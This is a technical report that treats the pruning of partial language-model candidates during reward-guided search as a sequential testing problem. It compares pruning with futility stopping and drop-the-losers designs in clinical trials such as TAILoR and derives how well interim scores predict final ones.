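# Pruning candidate generations on interim scores as a sequential testing problem

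## Two procedures that stop early: reward-guided search and clinical trials

Reward-guided search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one for quality, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Long answers take a lot of computation, so many versions of the method score unfinished answers and abandon the weak ones, which is called early pruning. Medical researchers face a similar decision when they look at a clinical trial's data partway through and consider ending the trial or dropping one of its treatments. Statisticians treat that decision as a problem of sequential testing, which means drawing conclusions from data they inspect repeatedly as it comes in, and they have worked out in some detail how often it goes wrong.

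### Best-of-N and the models that score

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It chooses each token partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt usually produce different texts. Each text, finished or not, is a candidate. A reward model, or scorer, takes the prompt and a candidate and returns a number called a reward. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as one for which, given the same prompt, a response with a higher reward is preferable to one with a lower reward. The reward may reflect what people like, or whether mathematics or code is correct. Trained scorers meet this definition only approximately.

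Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a scorer. The model generates N candidates independently and finishes all of them, the scorer rates each one, and the program returns the candidate with the highest score. If the prompt is to multiply 17 by 24 and N is 4, the candidates' answers might be 408, 408, 380 and "about 500", and a decent scorer will rank one of the two correct candidates first. A fifth candidate would take about as much compute as each of the first four and would, on average, improve the result less.

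An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model also scores the intermediate steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design of a process reward model. The model is trained on examples in which people or automatic checks marked each step right or wrong. It takes the prompt and the steps written so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is the candidate's partial score. The final score is the scorer's number for the completed candidate.

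Plain best-of-N can also use a process reward model, but the program then needs a rule for combining each candidate's step scores into one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer, so in the multiplication example, 408 would get the combined score of the two texts that end in it.

A partial score can rate the steps already written or predict how the candidate will end. For pruning, the prediction is what matters. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may rate an incomplete solution without considering what it implies for the remaining steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines the reward of a step as the probability of reaching the correct answer from the text so far.

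### Beam search

Step-level beam search uses partial scores to decide which candidates to extend. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a version in which the model generates N first steps, the scorer picks the best N/M, the model generates M continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the answers end or reach a maximum length. Each round of scoring and dropping candidates is a check.

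In the 17 × 24 example, with N = 4 and M = 2, the four first steps might be to split 24 into 20 + 4, split 17 into 20 − 3, rewrite the product as 10 × 24 + 7 × 20 (a mistake), and round both numbers. If their partial scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the program keeps the two splits. The model continues each split twice, which gives four candidates again. These might be 340 + 68 and 340 + 64 from the first split, and 480 − 72 and 480 − 62 from the second. The scorer now has to compare candidates that share a first step as well as candidates that don't. If it does both well, the program keeps 340 + 68 and 480 − 72, which both lead to 408.

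*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) defines the procedure generally enough to include best-of-N as a special case. In that case, the program keeps every candidate and continues each one only once, so it drops none and uses the scorer only to choose at the end. At the other extreme, the program keeps a single candidate at each check, which is greedy search.

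Some methods, such as Speculative Rejection, prune without branching, so the pool of candidates shrinks. If four candidates would each run to 1,000 tokens and the program drops two of them after 250 tokens each, the model generates 2,500 tokens instead of 4,000.

Pruning may lower answer quality. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge model rated the potential of partial answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 100, and beam search kept 1 of 4, 2 of 8 or 5 of 20 at each step. Larger budgets improved results in every setting. But with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, beam search did worse than letting the model answer once without search, particularly at the smaller budgets.

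### Looking at a trial before it ends

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to arms. Each arm receives one treatment, and the control arm receives the existing treatment or none. For each new treatment, the investigators compute a test statistic, roughly the difference in outcomes between its arm and the control divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They declare the treatment effective if the statistic passes a critical value they set beforehand.

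A clinical trial can reach the wrong conclusion in two ways. A type I error, or false discovery, is declaring that a treatment works when it does not. A type II error, or miss, is failing to show that a treatment works when it does. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss when the true effect has a stated size. Testing several treatments in one trial creates more chances of a false discovery. In *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials*, Bratton, Parmar and colleagues (2016) therefore distinguish the probability of recommending one particular ineffective treatment from the probability of recommending at least one.

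An interim analysis examines a trial's accumulated data before the planned end, often for ethical reasons. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, recount a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic tumours that opened in February 1986. In October 1989 the organisers ran an analysis, mainly to check data quality. They found much higher mortality among the neutron patients, a result nobody had planned for, and suspended the trial.

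In modern trials, investigators specify in advance the conditions for stopping early. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline that the US drug regulator released for comment, distinguishes stopping for efficacy, when the evidence of benefit is compelling, from stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show any benefit. Investigators can also apply a futility rule to one arm and continue the others. Chow and Chang (2008), in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, call this a drop-the-losers design and point out that it may have no statistical power at the stage when investigators drop an arm, because the sample size was chosen for the final analysis.

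A small trial called TAILoR used all of these rules. It tested whether telmisartan, a blood-pressure drug, reduces insulin resistance in people taking medication for HIV. Three arms received daily doses of 20, 40 and 80 mg, and a control arm did not receive the drug. *When to keep it simple* (Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap, 2019) gives the rules in terms of a test statistic that is positive when the results favour the drug. At the interim analysis, a statistic above 2.782 for any dose would end the trial as a success, and a statistic below 0 would drop that dose. A dose with a statistic between these limits would continue to a second stage, where its statistic had to exceed 2.086 on the combined data from both stages. The design limited the probability of any type I error to 5%, and the sample size gave 90% power to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation.

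*TAILoR (TelmisArtan and InsuLin Resistance in Human Immunodeficiency Virus [HIV])* (Pushpakom, Kolamunnage-Dona and colleagues, 2019) reports that the investigators dropped the 20 and 40 mg doses at the interim analysis, which had complete data from 154 patients, because their test statistics were below zero. The 80 mg dose showed some improvement but did not reach the 2.782 threshold, so the trial continued with that dose. Its final statistic was 0.347, which means that the dose that had looked most promising at the interim analysis showed no significant effect on insulin resistance.

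### How the parts correspond

| Clinical trial | Reward-guided search | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Candidate | An arm holds many patients; a candidate is a single text |
| Patient data | Tokens written so far | Patients respond separately; each token depends on those before it |
| Interim analysis | Check | Closely |
| Interim test statistic | Partial score | The statistic compares an arm with a control; the program usually compares candidates with one another |
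| Futility stop for one arm | Pruning | A committee can overrule the stop; the program simply carries it out |
| Success stop | Early commitment to a leader | Trials require strong evidence first; greedy search commits at every check |
| Type II error | False pruning | Closely, once it is clear which candidate counts as good |
| Type I error | Returning a bad answer because it scored high | A trial can recommend nothing; best-of-N always returns something |

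The correspondence between the two procedures fails in what their interim results estimate. At TAILoR's interim analysis, the 80 mg dose had a fixed true effect, and data from more patients could only make the estimate more precise. A half-written candidate has no fixed outcome, because its outcome also depends on text the model has not written yet. From the same first step, 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, one continuation reaches 340 + 68 and another makes an error and reaches 340 + 64. Even a perfect scorer could therefore give only the probability that a candidate will end correct, and a candidate with a probability of 0.7 will still end wrong three times in ten.

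The partial score is therefore closer to what trialists call an intermediate outcome, which they can measure early and use as a stand-in for the result they care about. Wason and colleagues accept using an intermediate outcome to decide which arms to drop only if it is highly predictive of the main outcome.

Pruning a candidate corresponds to stopping a trial arm for futility. Dropping an arm can only remove a treatment's chance of being recommended, so a futility rule raises the risk of type II error (missing an effective treatment) but not of type I error (recommending a useless one). The FDA draft relies on this asymmetry when it recommends futility rules that investigators may override. If they keep an arm that the rule would have dropped, the type I error rate stays within its limit, provided that they set the success criteria without assuming the rule would be followed.

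Ashby and Machin describe a possible miss of this kind. Investigators in Cambridge stopped a trial of breast cancer surgery in patients with stage II disease because those who had the simple operation were faring better, and continuing seemed unlikely to produce a result in favour of the radical operation. A later trial in London found better ten-year survival among stage II patients who had the radical operation. The conflicting results do not establish which trial was right, and Ashby and Machin doubt that the evidence in either was strong enough to justify stopping. Because the Cambridge trial had stopped, it could no longer help resolve the question.

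Joo and Klabjan point out that in search, a score that is too low can permanently remove a promising candidate, while a score that is too high can waste computation on a bad one. A later check can correct the second mistake if a good candidate is still in the pool, but it can't correct the first. The TAILoR trial could end without recommending a dose, whereas a search that has discarded its good candidates still returns the best of what remains, so the user gets a wrong answer.

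Stopping for success differs from stopping for futility, although it also removes candidates. *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic* gives an example with three treatments and five planned analyses. One treatment is dropped for futility at the second analysis, and another crosses the success boundary at the fourth, which ends the trial. The third has crossed neither boundary and counts as ineffective only because the trial is over. A program that commits early to a leading candidate likewise rejects the runners-up only because it has stopped. The closest work on language models may be *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), which compares best-of-N with optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop drawing and accept a candidate already drawn. When a beam search keeps only one candidate, pruning the rest and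 committing to the leader are the same operation.

### Three meanings of false pruning

False pruning means dropping a candidate that the program should have kept, and authors use three standards to decide which candidates those are. Under the first, the program should have kept the eventual top scorer, which best-of-N would have returned. Under the second, it should have kept a candidate that would have ended with the right answer. Under the third, which applies to the whole pool, the search has failed once no viable prefix is left. Joo and Klabjan define a viable prefix as an unfinished candidate that some continuation can still bring to the correct answer.

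The standards can disagree about a single cut. Here are invented figures for four half-written candidates, of which the program keeps two.

| Candidate | Partial score | Final score if finished | Answer if finished | Viable at the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | wrong | yes |
| B | 0.75 | 0.65 | wrong | no |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | wrong | no |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | correct | yes |

The program keeps A and B and drops C and D. C would have finished with the top score, but its answer was persuasive and wrong, so the user is no worse off without it. D was correct, but best-of-4 would have chosen C over it anyway. A's prefix is still viable, because a new continuation from the same point could reach the right answer even though A's current one would not. This helps only if the program branches. If it just finishes the surviving candidates, it will return A's wrong answer.

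Suppose instead that the partial scores had favoured B and C. The program would have kept the top scorer, so a study that counted only lost top scorers would record a success, even though no continuation of B or C could reach the correct answer.

Losing the top scorer is the easiest of these errors to measure, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Even a wide beam may not prevent it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a task with answers H steps long in which beam search misses the highest-reward answer at every beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is 512 for answers of 20 steps. By the halfway point, the search has rejected every candidate with a particular first step.

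Viability is harder to define. For a program with a limited budget, it depends on whether a correct continuation is likely enough to appear. Taken literally, the definition admits almost any text, because a model can always write that it has made a mistake and start again.

A researcher who studies pruning can let the dropped candidates run to the end and count how many good ones were lost, though this uses the computation that pruning was supposed to save. The TAILoR investigators could not check their decision to drop the 20 and 40 mg arms in this way, because they could not send those arms through the second stage afterwards.

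A count of wrongly dropped candidates does not measure how good the survivor is. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose scores err upward, so the winner's score tends to exceed its true quality. This report calls the excess winner's inflation. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) finds this kind of systematic overestimation in beam search, and trialists know it from treatments they select at an interim analysis. For any pruning rule, we therefore need to know both how often it drops the right candidate and how inflated the winner's score is.

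## What a partial score says about the final score

Pruning on partial scores works only if candidates' final ranking tends to match their ranking at the interim check. Trial statisticians have an exact formula for how closely an interim result tracks the final one. The formula also applies to language models, but only under simple assumptions that are often wrong.

### Interim and final results in a trial

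*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple trial in which each patient receives both treatments in random order and the investigators record the difference in outcome. The differences are independent, and each has variance 1. After n of the N planned patients, the test statistic is the sum of the differences so far divided by √n. The information fraction, t, is n/N.

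The final sum is the interim sum plus whatever the remaining patients contribute. The two parts come from different people, so they are independent, a property that statisticians call independent increments. The covariance of the interim and final sums, which measures how far they vary together, is therefore just the variance of the part they share, which is n. To get the correlation, we divide by the two standard deviations:

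correlation = n / (√n × √N) = √(n/N) = √t

An interim result has a correlation of 0.5 with the final result at a quarter of the information and 0.71 at half.

The formula also covers more complicated trials. In general, the information in an estimate is one divided by its variance, and t is the information at the interim analysis divided by the information at the end. In a survival trial, t is roughly the share of the expected deaths or relapses that have already occurred. According to *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, the normal distribution with this correlation holds, at least approximately, for a very wide range of designs and outcomes.

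In a trial with several arms, the test statistics of different arms are also correlated, because they use the same control patients. *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason, Stallard and colleagues, 2016) gives the covariance between one arm's interim statistic and another's final statistic as ½√t. The effect of the shared controls cancels when the investigators rank the arms, and the difference between two arms at the interim analysis still has a correlation of √t with their final difference. Similarly, candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty, which also cancels in their ranking.

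### Adding up token scores

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, reach the same formula for language models. They prune candidates partway through a reasoning step, and they use what they call a common toy model to decide how long to wait. The model assumes that a candidate's token scores are independent draws from one distribution. The partial score is the sum over the first τ tokens, and the final score is the sum over all L tokens. The derivation is the same as the one for patients, and the correlation between the partial and final scores is √(τ/L). For a correlation of 0.8, the program would have to wait until the language model had written 64% of the tokens.

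Unlike the toy model, a real scorer such as a process reward model rates the text so far as a whole, so one sign error can undo the credit for everything before it. The toy model also leaves out lasting differences between candidates. If some candidates earn a higher average score per token from the start, their early scores are evidence about their later ones, which raises the correlation between partial and final scores above √(τ/L). If such differences account for half the variance of the final scores, the correlation at a quarter of the tokens is 0.63 instead of 0.5.

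### Calibrated forecasts

A more general argument needs neither sums nor independence. Call a partial score calibrated if the candidates that receive a given partial score go on to average the same number as their final score. Candidates with a partial score of 0.6, for example, would have final scores that average 0.6. Write P for the partial score and F for the final one. The forecast error, F − P, then averages zero at every value of P, so it is uncorrelated with P. The covariance of P and F is therefore the variance of P, and

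correlation = √(Var(P) / Var(F))

The ratio under the root serves as the information fraction. Suppose that half of the possible first steps for 17 × 24 lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and the calibrated forecasts have a variance of 0.09. The information fraction is then 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, and the correlation is its square root, 0.61, however short the first step is. Under this definition, information can arrive at any rate, and a long solution may get most of it from one decisive line.

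The ideal partial score is the expected final score given all the text so far. As the text grows, this forecast forms a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use this idea to estimate averages over everything a language model might write. They express a finished text's value as a starting number plus one change for each token, which is possible for any way of scoring unfinished text. Their estimate would have no sampling error with the ideal scoring, but that is generally too hard to compute, so they approximate it.

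Trial statisticians rely on the same equation. In *Independent Increments and Group Sequential Tests*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2025) say that normally distributed statistics have independent increments when the covariance between an interim statistic and any later one equals the variance of the interim statistic. They warn that this condition fails for several statistics used in practice, including a survival test that gives extra weight to early events. They restore it by taking a weighted combination of the current statistic and earlier ones.

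A researcher with a badly calibrated scorer could do something similar by predicting the final score from all the partial scores so far. Correcting a single partial score achieves less. A correction that only stretches or shifts the scale keeps the candidates in the same order, so a program that drops the lowest-ranked half will drop the same ones. Calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking. A scorer that gave every candidate the average final score for its prompt would be perfectly calibrated, but all the candidates for a prompt would be tied.

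### How often two candidates change places

For two candidates, we can turn the correlation into an exact error rate. Assume that the scores are normally distributed and that the candidates are exchangeable, meaning that nothing favours either one before scoring. Let ρ be the correlation between their difference in partial score and their difference in final score. For independent candidates, this is the same as the correlation between one candidate's partial and final scores. The probability that the candidate behind at the check finishes ahead is

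arccos(ρ) / π

After rescaling, we can plot the two differences as a random point on a plane, with every direction from the origin equally likely. One line through the origin separates the points where the first candidate leads at the check from those where the second does. Another line does the same for the final score, and the angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). The order changes when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

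| Information fraction | Correlation | Probability that the order changes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0.87 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 0.95 | about 1/10 | 0.80 |

Kendall's tau, in the last column, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that change it. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the standard conversion for normal data, Greiner's relation, as tau = (2/π) arcsin(ρ). The arccos formula is the same relation rearranged. The relation does not strictly need normal data, because the argument uses only the symmetry of the plot. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) cites an 1899 footnote by Sheppard for this observation.

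A check at half the information puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, half as many as a coin toss would. The loss in final score is smaller than this error rate suggests, because candidates that change places tend to finish close together. If the program keeps whichever candidate leads at the check, it retains on average a share ρ, the correlation between interim and final scores, of the gain it would have made by finishing both and taking the better one. At a quarter of the information, it picks the wrong candidate a third of the time but still keeps half of the gain on average.

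A large lead is less safe than it may look. With a quarter of the information collected, a candidate that trails by two standard deviations of the difference in partial scores still finishes ahead in 12% of cases.

### Measured correlations

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured how partial scores relate to final scores in ordinary conversation, using 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B generated the responses in fixed-length blocks of tokens. The correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 29% to 8%. If a full response is four blocks long, the token-sum model predicts correlations of 0.5 and 0.87, which is close to the measured value for the first block but too low for the third.

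Cheshmi and colleagues report high correlations from much less text. They scored partial texts of 8 to 512 tokens written by models solving mathematics problems. The correlation with the final score exceeded 0.78 at 32 tokens. Both the correlation and Kendall's tau were above 0.9 at 64 tokens and then levelled off. In a separate comparison, the score halfway through a step explained 63% of the variance in the final score with one process reward model and 72% with another. These R² values directly estimate the information fraction, and both exceed the 50% expected under the token-sum model.

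However, Cheshmi and colleagues use "final score" to mean the score at the end of the current reasoning step, and an answer may have many steps. Their figures show that a scorer's rating of half a step predicts its rating of the whole step, which is much easier than predicting how the answer will end. By their formula, a correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a total length of about 53 tokens, which is plausible for a few lines of algebra but not for a full solution. For a 1,000-token answer, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.18 at 32 tokens, and two candidates would swap ranks by the end 44% of the time.

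The short steps may also explain why the correlation levels off after 64 tokens. If a step has ended by then, its partial and final scores are identical, so including such steps would raise the correlation even though nothing is being predicted.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each response after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final score had a partial score of 2.92. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept this response and saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

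Nobody can know that cut-off in advance, so the figure is the most that a single cut at 256 tokens could have saved without losing the top scorer. The example may also be an easy one, because the prompt asked how to hack into someone's bank account, and a reader can usually tell from the first sentence whether a response is a refusal.

Sun and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts and found that partial and final scores were positively related. Separate correlations are the right measure for pruning, which only compares candidates for the same prompt. Pooling candidates from easy and hard prompts can make the correlation look strong even when the scorer ranks each prompt's candidates badly, because easy prompts raise both scores. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary between prompts, so the same cut may be much riskier for some prompts than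 for others.

### Where the model breaks down

The formulas assume that a partial score is meant to forecast the final one, but developers usually train reward models on finished responses. They train the model to score the better of two complete responses higher, which doesn't constrain its scores for fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that this training allows a reward model to give unfinished text arbitrary scores. The correlations above show that real scorers do carry over to fragments to some extent, but a developer would have to measure how well each one does.

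One remedy is to train the scorer to predict the expected final score, which Sun and colleagues suggest for future work. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes predicting the score of the best possible completion, which is closer to a test of whether a prefix is viable than to a forecast of its final score. This score can't rise as the text grows, because each new token rules out some completions and adds none. It therefore tends to overestimate the final score early on, and a partial candidate can score highly because of a completion the model would almost never write.

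Clinical trials have also run into trouble when the interim and final analyses measured different things. Ortega-Villa and colleagues describe LUME-Lung 2, which tested the drug nintedanib in patients with lung cancer. The main outcome was how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, as judged by central reviewers. The interim analysis used the judgments of the trial's own doctors, because central reviews existed only for patients whose disease had progressed. After 48.5% of the planned events, the estimated chance of a significant final result was about 10%, below the trial's threshold of 20%, and the monitoring board recommended that enrolment stop. About sixteen months later, the centrally reviewed data showed a statistically significant benefit.

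A later reanalysis listed the difference between the two kinds of assessment as a possible cause, along with chance and imbalances between the groups. The forecast was also fragile because it assumed the weak interim trend would continue. Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that the chance of success would have been 62% under the treatment effect the investigators assumed when they planned the trial.

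A partial score can also mislead when reasoning changes direction late. A model may try an odd substitution, or follow a wrong path and then correct itself, and a scorer that sees only the text so far may mark the detour as a mistake. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a process reward model could find the first error in a solution. The reward model picked the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it could not see the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could, largely because it stopped penalising useful detours. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their own method and name creative writing and code that needs backtracking as tasks where early scores may mislead.

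Even a perfect forecast of the final score would reproduce that score's errors. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote eight answers to each problem in six sets of mathematics questions. On average, at least one of the eight was correct for 61.4% of the problems. When their 4-billion-parameter scorer chose among the finished answers, its choice was correct for 50.1%. Pruning that always kept the highest-scoring answer would not change this eleven-point gap.

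A high correlation between the partial and final scores is weak evidence that the partial score tracks quality. If the partial score has a correlation of 0.8 with the final score, and the final score has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, the correlation between the partial score and true quality could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. A persistent scorer error, such as a bonus for confident prose, can even make the partial score look more reliable, because it moves both scores in the same direction.

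### Scoring a step together with its continuation

A program can improve its forecast by having the model write ahead before the program scores a step. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) does this by generating several continuations of each candidate step and averaging their scores. As the number of continuations grows, the average approaches the ideal forecast but can't beat it.

If the ideal forecast explains a quarter of the variance in the final score, its correlation with that score is 0.5. The score of one sampled continuation has a correlation of only 0.25 with the score of another continuation from the same point. Averaging the scores of four continuations raises this to 0.38, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.46. Sampling continuations is therefore worthwhile mainly when the scorer rates unfinished text poorly. If the program keeps a continuation as the candidate's text, it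 has the final score, but it has also used the compute needed to finish the candidate.

Zhang and colleagues measured the added computation and the change in accuracy when the scorer reads a step along with one continuation. In best-of-8, the continuations already exist, so reading them used only 15.9% more tokens. Average accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.0%. In a greedy search that chose among eight candidate steps at a time, the model had to complete all eight before the scorer could compare them. Average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.0%, but the search used 71.7% more tokens and took 42.4% longer.

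## Dropping a fixed share of candidates at each check

The simplest way to use partial scores is a fixed-share cut, which ranks the candidates and drops a set number or share of the lowest, whatever their scores. Clinical trialists call the equivalent a drop-the-losers design. Both make the total compute or sample size predictable, but neither limits how often a good candidate is dropped. That depends on how well the partial scores predict the final ones and on how many candidates the program keeps.

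### Two pruning algorithms

Speculative Rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, exploits spare memory. A GPU, the processor that runs the model, has to store data for every token of every candidate, so memory use grows as the candidates get longer. Best-of-N has to leave room for N finished answers, and much of that room is empty at the start. Speculative Rejection fills it with extra candidates, far more than the GPU could finish:

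1. The model extends all the candidates until the GPU is about to run out of memory.
2. The reward model scores every candidate. A candidate that has already ended gets its final score.
3. The program drops the lowest-scoring share, α, of the candidates.
4. The model resumes writing the others, and the cycle repeats until every survivor has ended.
5. The program returns the survivor with the highest final score.

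With α = 0, the method is best-of-N. Above zero, a smaller α makes the cuts milder and more frequent, which leads to higher final scores but takes slightly longer.

The program checks the candidates when they fill the hardware's memory. If the prompt is short, starting with twice as many candidates fills the memory when each is about half as long, so the program makes its first cut on less evidence.

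Step 2 also ranks finished and unfinished candidates together. In the bank-account example, the best response scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. A short response that had already ended with a score of 5 would have outranked it at the check.

Cheshmi and colleagues drop candidates partway through each step of a beam search. In an ordinary beam search, the model completes all N candidate steps before the scorer ranks them. With early rejection, the model writes only the first τ tokens of each step, then completes the N/M candidates with the best partial scores and writes M continuations of each. If N is 16, M is 4 and τ is 64, the model writes the first 64 tokens of each of 16 steps, completes the four with the best scores and starts four continuations from each. In every round, it avoids writing the rest of the other 12 steps.

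A more recent fixed-share method uses the language model as its own scorer. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), the model rates its partial solutions in random groups of four, and the program drops the lowest-rated quarter every 2,048 tokens. Averaging up to three rounds of ratings before each cut raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, as we would expect if averaging removes random noise from the interim scores.

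### The drop-the-losers trial

The multi-stage design of Wason and colleagues follows the same rule. A 4:2:1 trial begins with four treatments and a control. At the first interim analysis, the investigators rank the treatments by test statistic and drop the two lowest. At the second, they drop one more. They recommend the last treatment only if its final statistic exceeds a critical value, c.

Because the rule is fixed, the investigators can calculate in advance how often the trial will recommend the best treatment. They start from the least favourable configuration, in which one treatment has an effect just large enough to matter and all the others have the largest effect that doctors would still consider uninteresting. The probability of a correct recommendation is lowest in this configuration, among all those in which at least one treatment is worthwhile and no treatment's effect falls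 between these two values.

Suppose treatment 1 is the good one. One way for it to win is for the treatments to finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. This requires that

- at the first analysis, treatments 1 and 2 both beat treatment 3, which beats treatment 4;
- at the second analysis, treatment 1 beats treatment 2; and
- at the end, the statistic for treatment 1 exceeds c.

The test statistics are jointly normal, and their covariances follow the √t formula, where t is the ratio of the patient numbers at the two analyses. A computer can therefore calculate the probability of this finishing order directly. The other three treatments are interchangeable, so their 3! = 6 orders are equally likely, and the probability of recommending treatment 1 is six times the probability of this order. With K treatments, the multiplier is (K − 1)!.

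In a search, nobody specifies in advance how much better one candidate will be than the others. A similar calculation for candidates therefore can't use assumed effects like these and has to average over the differences that arise by chance.

### Why a fixed cost is useful

In a trial that drops treatments when they cross a threshold, the number of patients depends on the results. Wason and colleagues point out that investigators generally have to apply for enough funding to run the largest possible trial, and can't tell how long they will need their staff. In a drop-the-losers trial, the number of patients is fixed in advance.

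A GPU's memory is also limited. If every candidate passed a score threshold, memory could run out, whereas dropping a fixed share always frees a known amount. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) prune unfinished images on a fixed schedule because it makes memory use and running time predictable.

The disadvantage is that the rule drops the same share however good or bad the candidates are. If all the treatments in a trial are harmful, a drop-the-losers design still continues with the least harmful one. Similarly, a search on a hard prompt keeps using tokens on the best candidates even if they are all bad. For trials, Wason and colleagues suggest adding a minimum standard that treatments must meet to continue. If all the treatments work, the trial will probably drop an effective one. This is less of a problem in search,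 because the user needs only one correct answer.

### Savings in patients

Wason and colleagues calculated how many patients interim analyses would save in a trial like TAILoR, with four treatments, a 5% limit on false discoveries and 90% power. Without interim analyses, the trial needs 420 patients. If outcomes were available immediately, a single interim analysis that kept only the best treatment would reduce this by 14%.

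TAILoR measured its outcome 24 weeks after treatment began. If such a trial recruits two patients a week, 48 patients are still awaiting their results at the interim analysis. Their results can't be used in the decision, and results from those in the dropped arms aren't used later. The saving falls to 7.1%, and at four patients a week it disappears. At two a week, a 4:2:1 trial needs 363 patients if its analyses are well timed. If they are equally spaced, it needs 390, which is almost no improvement over a trial with a single well-timed interim analysis.

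If a search program keeps generating text while the scorer works, it wastes tokens on candidates that are about to be dropped, much as a clinical trial wastes patients on arms that are later dropped. Pausing generation avoids this waste, but the program then has to wait for the scores.

In *A Multi‐Stage Drop‐the‐Loser Design With Superiority Boundaries*, Greenstreet, Khan and colleagues (2026) add a rule for stopping early. They designed a trial of three drugs to prevent an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. The investigators drop one drug at each interim analysis and end the trial if every remaining drug has passed a success boundary. The boundary falls from 3.47 at the first analysis to 2.00 at the last. The table compares this design with three others, all with 90% power.

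| Design | Maximum patients | Expected, no drug works | Expected, one drug works well | Expected, all three work well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim analyses | 2,276 | 2,276 | 2,276 | 2,276 |
| Drop the loser | 1,827 | 1,827 | 1,827 | 1,827 |
| Drop the loser, with success boundaries | 1,854 | 1,847 | 1,596 | 1,485 |
| Success and futility thresholds for each drug | 2,436 | 1,609 | 1,603 | 1,592 |

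The success boundaries add 27 patients to the maximum sample size but reduce the average by 231 if one drug works well. The threshold design needs the fewest patients when no drug works, because it can drop all three, but its maximum is 582 patients higher. Stopping early for success would save less in search, because the model still has to finish writing the leading candidate, while a trial needs no further work to produce its result.

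### A calculation with 64 candidates

This calculation estimates how often a fixed-share cut drops the eventual top scorer, using simple assumptions rather than measured data. Suppose a model writes 64 candidates and the program keeps the 16 with the highest partial scores at a single check. The candidates are independent, and their partial and final scores are each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate's partial and final scores have correlation ρ.

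A quarter of a normal population lies above 0.674, so a candidate needs a partial score of about 0.674 to survive. The highest of 64 final scores has mean m = 2.34 and variance v = 0.205. If the top scorer's final score is F, its partial score has mean ρF and variance 1 − ρ². Averaging over the possible values of F gives a mean of ρm and a variance of 1 − ρ² + ρ²v. The chance that the partial score falls below the cut is then approximately

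1 − Φ((ρm − 0.674) / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table also gives the time of the check and the saving in tokens under the token-sum model, in which ρ is the square root of the share of tokens already written.

| Correlation | Chance of losing the top scorer | Tokens written at the check | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29% | 25% | 56% |
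| 0.71 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 64% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 81% | 14% |

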